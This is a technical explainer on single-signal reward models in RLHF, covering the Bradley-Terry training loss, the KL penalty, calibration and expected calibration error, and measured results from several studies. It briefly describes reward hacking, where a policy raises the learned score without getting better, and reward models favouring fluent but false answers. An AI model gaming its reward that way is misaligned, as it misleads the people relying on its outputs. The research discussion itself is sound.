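# Single-signal reward models: calibration across domains, coverage of human preferences, and annotation cost

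## What is a single-signal reward model, and what is said against it?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number rating the answer's quality. Developers build it from a language model, train it on records of which answers people (or other AI systems) preferred, and use its scores to train a chatbot further. Researchers call a reward single-signal or monolithic when one learned score is the only reward, regardless of the task, the quality being judged or the person asking.

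Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. RLHF exists because for many requests nobody can write down what makes an answer good. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, this has no right answer that a program could check, so people can judge the poems only by preference. Such preferences are easy to express. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to demonstrate it or write a formula for it.

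### How preferences become a reward

RLHF starts from a language model that can already answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Developers first collect preference pairs, for which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a judge says which is better. Some early projects let judges mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers still reduced the mark to a win or loss before training. A win means only that the judge preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong. The comparisons for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, came from 33,000 prompts.

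Next they fit the reward model. The usual construction takes a copy of the same language model and adds a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number, r. To connect these numbers with the judges' labels, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

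P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a difference of zero gives 50%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels the judges actually gave become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

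Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.6. The difference, called the margin, is 1.4. Since e^(−1.4) is about 0.25, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / 1.25, or about 80%. If the judge preferred A, the loss is about 0.22. If the judge preferred B, the loss is about 1.62, and its gradient with respect to the margin is about four times as large. Training on many thousands of pairs produces scores whose differences fit the labels as well as the network allows.

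Both formulas depend only on the margin between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.6 would give the same 80%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that the score of a single answer therefore has no probabilistic meaning. This matters for anyone who wants one score to cover every task, because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt and doesn't tie scores on one prompt to scores on another. A recipe and a contract clause that both score 2.0 may differ in quality.

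In the last step the developers train the chatbot itself, which the literature calls the policy. The policy writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Left to run freely, this tends to go wrong. Casper and colleagues note that language models often end up producing nonsensical text when nothing ties them to their starting point. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift:

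maximise: average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer, π is the policy and π₀ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the log-probability of an answer under π minus its log-probability under π₀, averaged over answers generated by the policy, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The developer sets β by hand, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from π₀ to get a higher score.

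Lambert derives the policy that would solve this problem exactly. It multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In the example above, the margin of 1.4 multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(1.4/β), which is about four when β is 1 and more than a million when β is 0.1. Real training runs only approximate this policy, but the formula shows that the size of a margin affects the finished chatbot, not just which answer scored higher.

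A cheaper way to use the same reward model is best-of-N. The developer samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. Nothing about the underlying model changes, and only the order of the scores counts. (When developers go on to fine-tune the model on the winning answers, they call it rejection sampling.)

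Either way, the score is a stand-in for what people want, and a policy can raise it without getting better, which is known as reward hacking. Hand-written rewards, the alternative in 2017, have the same problem, and critics of learned rewards did not claim that they were better. Casper and colleagues list as an advantage of RLHF that learning from human judgements can reduce reward hacking compared with a formula written in advance.

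Published training recipes no longer use this pipeline on its own. RLHF is now one of several stages, alongside training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs tests on a piece of code. The last training stage for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, combined such checks with learned preference rewards. Lambert reports that some more recent developers train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and merge them into one. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a router that sends each of the policy's attempts to a rule-based check, to a written list of marking criteria, or to both. The older arrangement persists where the task allows no check. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still describes a model that reduces preferences to one number as the typical RLHF set-up, and argues for replacing it.

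### Four things "single" can mean

Critics of the single reward do not all have the same target. The word can refer to any of these:

1. One model. The same network scores poems, proofs and medical advice.
2. One output number. Correctness, safety, tone and brevity all end up in one figure.
3. One pooled training set. Pairs from every kind of task go into the same pot, and the loss treats them alike.
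4. One pooled population of judges. The labels come from many people, and the reward model has no record of who said what.

The standard pipeline is single in all four ways, which makes them easy to confuse, but developers can change one without changing the others. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues several designs that do this. An ensemble averages several reward models, but if they all learned from the same pairs, the training set and the judges are as pooled as before. Another design puts a different system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the text) in front of pairs from different domains. The model is still one network with one output, but it can apply one standard to code and another to conversation.

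Reward models that score several attributes separately are harder to classify. One in the survey also has a gating layer that sets how much each attribute counts for the task at hand. But the optimisation step described above needs a single number for each answer, so the scores must still be combined. Separate scores do let the developer see the parts and change their weights, though how much this helps depends on whether the weights were the problem.

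In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) observe that giving each answer a fixed score amounts to averaging the preferences of all the judges who gave feedback, and that the average may match no actual person. They also mention that developers have to train the judges to agree with one another, because the method assumes one underlying standard. This training hides the problem. AI feedback, where a language model supplies the labels, does not restore any variety, and if one model writes all the labels, there is only one judge.

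*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled labels cannot tell cases where all annotators agree from cases where they split evenly. Taken literally, this is too strong, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a unanimous vote pushes the margin between the two answers' scores up, while an even split pushes it towards zero. But the pooled score doesn't show why a margin is narrow. If 60% of judges firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the best-fitting margin is about 0.41. It is also about 0.41 if every judge is nearly indifferent and picks A six times in ten. Choosing A would give a large minority an answer they dislike in the first case, but would matter little to anyone in the second.

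These distinctions determine what a given piece of evidence can show. If a reward model misjudges legal answers because its training set contains very few, adding a second score trained on the same pairs will not fix the problem. If the training set contains plenty but the model rewards length as well as accuracy, separate scores might help. If lawyers disagree about the answer, no single score will suit them all, even with more data or more attributes.

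### The three objections

This account follows the criticism of single-signal rewards in Gulhane and Indurthi's *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (October 2025). They write that such rewards "often lack confidence calibration across domain-specific tasks", miss "diverse aspects" of what people prefer, and take a great deal of labelling and training to build. The two researchers, at Zoom Communications, work on models that handle images as well as text, and their experiments combine a learned score with rule-based checks.

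A reward model is calibrated when the preference probabilities it implies match judges' choices, so that answers with a predicted 80% win rate win about 80% of the time. Gulhane and Indurthi use the word more loosely. They don't report a measure of calibration error, and their example is a reward model that favours a fluent but false description of a maths problem in an image over a correct one. This is a ranking error, and a model can make many of these and still be calibrated if it is suitably unsure about them, while a model that makes few can be badly overconfident.

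*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the stricter complaint that the usual one-number design is deterministic and overconfident because it cannot express uncertainty. A deterministic model is not necessarily overconfident, since a small margin already expresses doubt about which answer a judge will choose. But the complaint is partly right, because the margin of 1.4 in the worked example gives a probability of 80% whether the reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs or on none.

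The second objection, about coverage, contains two objections, because "diverse aspects" could mean the different qualities of an answer or the different things that people want. Gulhane and Indurthi's remedies, extra rewards for format and length, address the qualities. Casper and colleagues had described the problem with people two years earlier, under the heading "A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans". They cite three RLHF projects in which agreement between annotators, or between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. Standard methods treat the remaining disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limitation, meaning that fully overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They add that even one person's values are hard to fit into a reward function, because they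 shift with context and over time.

The third objection, annotation cost, also has a long history. Chaudhari and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large language models need thousands to millions of feedback data points, and that many people must work in parallel to collect them and repeat the work as the model improves. Gulhane and Indurthi argue that the burden is heavier for models that handle images, because a judge has to check the text against the picture and few good reward models of that kind are free to download.

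A reward model is cheaper than human judgment but more expensive than an answer key. Chaudhari and colleagues give saving money as one of the two reasons for having a reward model. Without one, a person would have to judge the policy's answers throughout training. An answer key would be cheaper still, but tasks such as writing a poem don't have one.

None of these objections implies another. A reward model can be calibrated but narrow if its 80% predictions come true 80% of the time but the judges were asked only about correctness, so the score doesn't account for tone. It can also predict the vote of the whole pool perfectly and still serve the outvoted 40% badly. It can be broad but costly if the developer pays specialists in a dozen fields to rate each answer on several attributes. A developer who downloads a free reward model avoids most of the cost but still doesn't know how well calibrated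 it is on contract law.

These objections have a common source in the shortage of labels. Chaudhari and colleagues define two coverage ratios: the share of all possible prompts for which anyone gave feedback, and the share of all possible answers to those prompts that anyone judged. Both are tiny. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model works in), there are about 10^45 possible answers just ten tokens long. Most of those are gibberish, so the raw count exaggerates the problem, but nearly all the text a reward model scores is still text that no judge has seen. Many different scoring functions fit the labelled pairs equally well but disagree on everything else. Buying more labels rules out some of these functions, but it raises costs and doesn't resolve differences between judges who want different things.

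## What does it mean for a reward model to be calibrated?

A reward model puts out scores, while calibration concerns probabilities, so a tester first uses the logistic function to turn each margin into a predicted probability. The reward model is calibrated if these predictions match judges' choices at every level of confidence. In symbols, with p̂ for the predicted probability that a judge prefers answer A:

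P(judge prefers A | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

This is pairwise calibration, and it is a property of groups of pairs. A single pair cannot confirm or refute a prediction of 80%, because the judge picks one answer or the other.

### Expected calibration error

Few pairs share exactly the same predicted probability, so testers sort them into bins, often ten, and compare the average prediction in each bin with what the judges did. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of pairs in it:

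ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the number of test pairs, and n_b is the number in bin b. Confidence_b is the average predicted probability for the higher-scoring answer, and accuracy_b is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred that answer.

Suppose a test has 200 pairs. On 100 of them the reward model's confidence is 90%, and it gets 75 right. On the other 100 its confidence is 60%, and it gets 60 right. The first bin is off by 15 points and the other by none, so:

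ECE = (100/200) · 15% + (100/200) · 0% = 7.5%

A reward model can have a low ECE and still be useless. If it gives every answer the same score, it predicts 50% for every pair, and with ties broken at random it will be right about half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. It lacks what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls sharpness, which means that predictions vary from case to case in an informative way. Testers therefore need to look at pairwise accuracy as well.

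Small test sets also inflate the measured calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated reward model is 80% confident on each of 100 pairs, it will rarely get exactly 80 right, since the standard error is 4 points. The formula takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 3 points in a bin of this size.

The order in which a dataset stores its pairs can also distort a calibration test. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, a 2026 paper on learning rewards for control tasks, uses data that always lists the preferred item second, so its plots of accuracy against confidence cover only half the range from 0 to 1. This is harmless if the tester groups pairs by confidence in the higher-scoring item. But a tester who counted how often the second item won would find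 100% in every bin, whatever the reward model predicted.

### A pooled figure can hide errors in every domain

Suppose half the test pairs come from casual chat and half from law, and the reward model's confidence is 80% on every pair. If it is right on 90% of the chat pairs and 70% of the legal ones, its overall accuracy is 80% and the pooled ECE is zero. But the model is underconfident by ten points on chat and overconfident by ten points on law. A developer who looked only at the pooled ECE would have no reason to investigate.

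*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with weather forecasts. Two kinds of day both get a 30% forecast of rain, but it rains on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second. The forecast is right on average, but too high for the first kind and too low for the second.

Errors can also cancel across features other than domain. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studies language models that supply preference labels in place of people. If such a judge is calibrated, its errors average zero at each level of confidence, but they can still follow a pattern. For instance, a judge might overrate long answers and underrate short ones by the same amount, and a reward model trained on its labels would learn to favour length.

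Calibration also depends on the mix of pairs. If the share of legal pairs in the example rises from half to nine-tenths, accuracy at 80% confidence falls to 72% and ECE rises from zero to 8%, even though the reward model hasn't changed. So a calibration figure from a general benchmark doesn't apply to a law firm's traffic.

The obvious remedy is to compute ECE separately for each domain, but this takes many more labels. If a tester spreads 2,000 pairs evenly over ten domains and five bins, each cell holds 40 pairs, and chance alone produces a gap of about 5 points at 80% confidence, half the size of the errors in the example. It's also unclear how finely to divide the domains. Law, for example, divides into contracts, tax and crime, and errors can cancel within each of those too.

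### Why scores on different prompts can't be compared

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, and let f(x) be any quantity that depends only on the prompt. Now define a new reward model by adding the two:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the new margin is:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + f(x) − r(x, B) − f(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same quantity to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the margins between them unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the training loss also stay the same. The quantity can differ for every prompt, say +5 for a recipe and −3 for a contract, and no amount of preference data can distinguish the shifted scores from the originals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the score's zero level as "arbitrary for each prompt".

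Adding f(x) to the reward is harmless for RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, states that the best policy is the same for r and r′. In the formula for that policy, adding f(x) multiplies every answer to the prompt by the same factor, e^(f(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Best-of-N is also safe because it only compares answers to the same prompt. Comparing two chatbots' average scores is safe if both answered the same prompts.

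A fixed threshold is not safe. Suppose a developer decides to show users only answers that score at least 1.0:

| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer | Margin | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | The better one |
| Contract clause | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.4 | Neither |
| Contract clause, with 3 added to both scores | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | Both |

The last two rows fit any set of preference pairs equally well. Whether the user sees two contract clauses or none depends on an offset that the training data doesn't determine. In practice, one network produces all the scores, which probably keeps the offsets of similar prompts fairly close, but the training data has no labels for checking this.

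Developers can choose by convention what a score of zero means. *Direct Preference Optimization* mentions earlier projects that shifted the scores to average zero on each prompt. A score of zero then marks a typical answer to that prompt, which may not be good enough. For example, the typical answer to a hard tax question could well be wrong.

Setting a score threshold for "acceptable" answers requires a different kind of label, in which someone judges each answer on its own as acceptable or not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes fitting a curve from scores to these labels, but warns that the right curve depends on the prompt. The same score can correspond to different levels of quality on a coding question and a creative one, so a developer would need labels for both.

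### Other things that researchers call calibration

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated reward" to mean an answer's rank among other answers to the same prompt. The researchers sample 100 answers from the model before RLHF. A new answer's calibrated reward is the share of these that it outscores, with ties counting half, so an answer that beats 80 of them gets 0.8. They derive a bound showing that, with 95% probability, this estimate is within about 0.14 of the true rank, which would take infinitely many samples to compute.

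Ranks remove the offset problem, because any change to the scores that preserves their order does not change the ranks. Balashankar and colleagues also plotted raw scores against ranks for ten prompts. On most of them, the points strayed far from a straight line, and by different amounts on different prompts. But this test involves no human judges, so a reward model that put every answer in exactly the wrong order would still produce ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. A rank threshold of 0.8 means "better than 80% of what the old model would write", which is a low standard on prompts where the old model was nearly always wrong.

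Thies and colleagues define calibration for complete rankings of the answers to a prompt, for smaller groups such as pairs, and for the top places. They prove that calibration on complete rankings guarantees calibration on pairs, but that with three or more answers, a model can be calibrated on every pair and still be miscalibrated on the complete ranking.

One of their counterexamples can be adapted to a reward model. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. Every pair then splits 50–50, so a reward model that gives all three answers the same score is right about every pair. Extended to three answers in the usual way, those equal scores also imply that each answer is the favourite of a third of the judges, but only one judge in six puts B first. This could matter for best-of-N, where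 people see only the top answer.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses "pairwise calibration" to mean agreement with the split of opinion among annotators. The method trains several reward models, gives each a weight, and adds up the weights of those that score A above B. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the total should be 60%. The error is the squared gap between these two figures, averaged over pairs. This definition is stricter than the frequency definition because it applies to each pair separately. Overconfidence on one pair can't offset underconfidence on another, so errors like those in the chat and law example would count in full.

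Finally, much of the literature on calibration and RLHF concerns the policy's confidence in its own answers rather than the reward model's calibration. A chatbot that states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time is overconfident, but its reward model might still predict judges' preferences well if the judges liked a confident tone.

### What a hard label loses

Suppose 51% of judges prefer A to B on one prompt, and 99% prefer C to D on another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct reward margins are 0.04 and 4.6. A typical preference dataset can record both pairs identically, as a win for the first answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that recording them identically makes calibration worse.

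For a recorded win, the loss, −log σ(margin), keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. A network big enough to memorise its training pairs can therefore keep increasing both margins, even though one of the two preferences was close to 50/50.

How much information about preference strength a dataset loses depends on how the developers collect the labels. If 100 judges each label the close pair and the developers keep every label, about 49 will choose B, and the training loss will settle at the right margin. If the developers keep only the majority vote, the pair is recorded as a win for A, and the dataset no longer shows that the judges were split. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that with one label per pair, the reward model can only recover the strength of a preference by generalising from similar pairs.

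The strength of a preference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a choice between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. The right choice depends on how much better or worse each of the three outcomes is, not just on their order.

### What developers can restore

The most direct repair is a soft label, which records a probability q that A is better instead of a win or a loss. The loss becomes:

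loss = −q · log σ(margin) − (1 − q) · log(1 − σ(margin))

This loss is lowest when σ(margin) equals q, so training now moves the margin for a 51% pair toward 0.04 instead of increasing it endlessly. The developer can set q to the share of annotators who chose A, though five annotators can only produce multiples of 20%. Hahami and colleagues suggest asking an AI judge for its confidence, which is cheaper. But if the judge is miscalibrated, the reward model will learn the judge's errors.

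Another approach is to infer the strength of a preference from indirect signs. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, but some annotators are faster than others on everything. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore rank comparisons by speed only within groups, such as those made by one annotator, and train the reward model to give the quicker decisions larger margins. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, this method needed 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training. For their language-model experiments, they used agreement between annotators instead of response times.

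In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) study reward models for role-playing chatbots. They object that the usual loss treats every pair of answers alike, however much the two differ in quality, and that asking annotators to rate the difference is expensive. Their method estimates the difference from how likely the reward model's own network would be to generate each answer, then subtracts that estimate from the margin inside the loss. They report a 13% improvement in ranking over the Bradley-Terry model, but ranking measures only order, and the method may not help calibration. Because training subtracts the estimate from the margin, the usual formula no longer converts the margin alone into a preference probability.

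Hahami and colleagues also recommend proper scoring rules, which are penalties that are lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 if A wins, 0 if it loses). Another is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. If 70% of judges prefer A, the average penalties are:

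| Prediction | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Both penalties are lowest at 70%. Accuracy, by contrast, is the same for predictions of 51% and 99%.

However, the Bradley-Terry loss is log loss, so it is already a proper scoring rule. Recording each comparison as a win or a loss discards the information, and a Brier score computed from the same hard labels can't recover it. The Brier score may still reduce the damage from a few mislabelled pairs, because its penalty for a confident mistake can't exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit.

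Another option is to leave training unchanged and rescale the margins afterwards. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every margin by one number, T, chosen on held-out pairs. In the example with an ECE of 7.5%, setting T to 2 turns the 90% predictions into 75%, which is correct, but it also turns the 60% predictions, which were already correct, into 55%. The ECE falls to 2.5%. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, could correct the first group and leave the other unchanged, but it needs more data to avoid fitting noise.

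Neither method helps with the chat and law example if the developer pools the domains. Chat needs a T of about 0.63 and law about 1.64, but the pooled data show no miscalibration. Separate temperatures would work if the developer has labelled pairs from each domain and can tell which domain a new prompt belongs to. They would also change how strongly RLHF optimizes for reward in one domain relative to another. A single temperature doesn't do this, since dividing all scores by 2 has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, which developers tune by hand anyway.

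Rescaling never changes which of two answers scores higher, so a perfectly corrected reward model would still be wrong on 30% of the legal pairs, but its stated confidence would be 70%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that the policy's answers change during RLHF, so a correction fitted to earlier answers stops being valid for the new ones.

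## How well calibrated are reward models when it is measured?

Reported expected calibration errors (ECEs) for reward models range from about 0.5% to 20%. The lowest come from tests on the kinds of data the models were trained on, and the highest from tests on machine-translated answers.

### One reward model, five kinds of data

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) measured how training one reward model on several kinds of data affects its calibration in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. They used five datasets of human preference pairs: chat judged for helpfulness, chat judged for harmlessness, conversations from the OpenAssistant project, answers written with the help of web search, and summaries. They first trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset. Then they trained one reward model on all five together.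 The table shows average accuracy and ECE over the five datasets, and the last column gives results for a fix they proposed.

| Parameters | Separate models | One model, plain mixing | One model, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 65.5%, ECE 3.6% | 62.4%, ECE 5.4% | 63.3%, ECE 3.6% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.1%, ECE 3.4% | 64.0%, ECE 4.6% | 64.0%, ECE 3.7% |
| 7 billion | 69.3%, ECE 3.3% | 70.1%, ECE 5.7% | 70.3%, ECE 4.6% |
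| 13 billion | 71.5%, ECE 2.8% | 70.9%, ECE 5.6% | 70.3%, ECE 5.0% |

Mixing data raised average ECE at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose slightly, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Mixing reduced accuracy by 3.1 points at the smallest size and only 0.6 at the largest, but the calibration gap between the mixed model and the separate ones grew from 1.8 points to 2.9. Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that larger reward models cope better with mixed data therefore holds for accuracy but not for calibration.

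The repair reweights the datasets during training. Each batch holds 16 pairs from each of the five datasets. The method computes how each dataset's pairs would change the network's last layer, then picks dataset weights, summing to 1, that make the combined change as small as possible. A dataset therefore gets less weight in a batch when its pairs would change the layer a lot in a different direction from the others.

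On the two chat datasets this roughly halved average ECE at 7 billion parameters, from 2.84% to 1.43%, with accuracy almost unchanged (72.4% before, 72.3% after). ECE fell from 1.82% to 0.80% on helpful chat and from 3.86% to 2.06% on harmless chat. Each test set had only about 2,300 pairs, so chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated reward model an ECE of around 1%. An ECE of 0.80% is therefore about as low as this test can measure, and small differences at this level mean little. Plain mixing didn't always make calibration worse. At 1.4 billion parameters, the mixed model had a lower ECE on harmless chat than the model trained on harmless chat alone (1.83% against 2.13%).

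Calibration was worse on the other three datasets. If the averages in the table weight all five datasets equally, the ECE on these three at 7 billion parameters must average about 7.6% with plain mixing, 6.7% with reweighting and 4.5% with separate models. This supports part of the first objection, since a single reward model's error was more than twice as large on some kinds of data as on others. But none of the five datasets covers law, medicine or any other field where specialists would have to provide the labels.

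The reweighted model is still one network that gives one score, so using a single score didn't prevent good calibration on the chat data. The way the developers mixed the data explains most of the loss of calibration there. On the other three datasets, separate models were still about two points better after reweighting.

Zeng and colleagues blame "over-rewarding". They argue that the loss keeps widening margins, including the part of a margin that reflects the quirks of one dataset. Their evidence only partly supports this. On helpful chat at 7 billion parameters, the unusually large positive margins averaged 1.05 with plain mixing and 0.81 after reweighting, which is consistent with their explanation. But the model trained on helpful chat alone had a higher average, 1.15, and less than half the ECE of the mixed model.

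### Did better calibration produce a better chatbot?

Zeng and colleagues also used the reward models to train a chatbot. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023, wrote four answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer the reward model scored highest. They did this once with the plainly mixed reward model and once with the reweighted one, then had GPT-4 compare the two chatbots. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. With the 7-billion-parameter reward models, GPT-4 preferred the chatbot from the reweighted model 45% of the time and the other 32%, with 23% ties. The smaller reward models gave nearly the same result.

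In a second comparison, they trained chatbots with several reward models of different ECEs and tested each chatbot against the same baseline, a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on good answers from the dataset. The reward models with lower ECE produced better chatbots.

The experiments can't show that better calibration caused the improvement. Picking the best of four answers uses only the order of the scores, and a reward model can become better calibrated without changing that order. So the two reward models must have ranked Alpaca's answers differently, even though they were equally accurate on the test pairs, and the lower ECE may only have been a sign of whatever made one ranking better. Calibration could matter more directly in reinforcement learning, where the size of a margin counts, but Zeng and colleagues tested only the best-of-four training method and list that as a limitation.

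### Unfamiliar text

Zeng and colleagues tested their reward models on familiar kinds of data. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one publicly available reward model, from OpenAssistant, under distribution shift. The model had to choose between two summaries of a text. The original texts and summaries were in English and resembled the model's training data. To create the shift, the researchers machine-translated the text, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

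| Text to be summarised | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals average confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin. On that assumption, translating the summaries cut accuracy by almost seven points but confidence by only one. Translating the text cut accuracy by two points and confidence by about six. This lowered ECE even though the reward model became slightly less accurate, because it had been far too confident to begin with.

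The first row reports an ECE of 14.5% on familiar English data. That is more than twice any value in Zeng and colleagues' table, so unfamiliar text can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

Translation doesn't let the tester control how unfamiliar the text becomes, so LeVine and colleagues also garbled the English originals by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random, with ten trials for each setting. When they garbled a small share of the words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. When they garbled most of the words, confidence fell enough to match accuracy, and calibration was excellent, even better than on intact English. The translated summaries behaved much like summaries with about 15% of their words garbled.

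This pattern has a simple explanation. A summary with a few wrong words still looks like a summary, so the reward model still gives the two candidates clearly different scores, even though the wrong words may have spoiled the facts that made one better. Once most of the words are random, neither candidate looks like a summary, and the scores presumably move closer together until the predicted probability is close to 50%. By then the original label means little, so accuracy is also close to 50%. The reward model is well calibrated but useless, like one that gives every answer the same score. LeVine and colleagues warn that the labels may no longer hold at this extreme, and that random word changes don't represent any real shift.

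Answers to specialised questions are probably similar to the lightly garbled summaries. A wrong answer about contract law can be fluent, well organised and styled like thousands of good answers in the training data, so little about it would lower the reward model's confidence. If so, the result supports the critics, but this is an inference from one model and one task, and LeVine and colleagues left changes in subject matter to future work.

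Replacing the text in the prompt with random words reduced the reward model's accuracy and confidence less than expected. This suggests that the model chose between summaries partly on how they read, with little regard for the text they were supposed to summarise.

LeVine and colleagues tested a way to detect unfamiliar text using only the reward model's scores for the two answers. The method adds up e^score for both answers and treats a low total as a sign of unfamiliar text. Given one comparison with translated summaries and one in English, it identified the translated one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For translated prompts, the figure was 63%. A developer who relied on this method would miss many unfamiliar cases or raise many false alarms.

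### Measurements from 2026

More recent work covers larger and better reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. Their ECE was typically below 10% on RewardBench, a widely used reward model benchmark.

This is a loose ceiling, since Thies and colleagues, in their advice on testing, give an ECE above 10% as an example of one that is clearly too high. The ETH researchers also chose their training settings partly for calibration, discarding any that produced an ECE above 5% on held-out pairs from one of the training datasets. A developer who tunes only for accuracy may therefore get worse calibration.

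The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, which makes a low ECE easier to achieve and less useful. When these models made confident predictions, they tended to be slightly overconfident. The researchers ranked the models overall by a measure that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. Gains on this measure shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

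*RewardUQ* also tests a response to the complaint that a score margin alone doesn't show whether the reward model learned from thousands of similar pairs or none. Each model it compares gives both a score and a range for that score. One design trains 20 small scoring networks on top of the same language model and uses their disagreement to set the range. The ranges for two answers then give lower and upper limits on the probability that one is preferred to the other. The calibration error of these limits was typically below 4%. But this error counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the limits. Limits of 0% and 100% would always give zero error, so a low error doesn't show that the ranges are informative.

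The researchers computed ECE separately for four categories (ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning) and then averaged the results. This stops overconfidence in one category from cancelling underconfidence in another. However, they discuss only the averages, so it is unclear from their results whether the reward models were worse calibrated on reasoning than on chat.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, report a much lower figure for a reward model that doesn't learn from preference pairs. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and used a language model to sort each user's next message into levels from rejection to satisfaction. They then trained the reward model to predict the level, using 186,000 examples. Its ECE on RM-Bench, another benchmark of paired answers, was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024.

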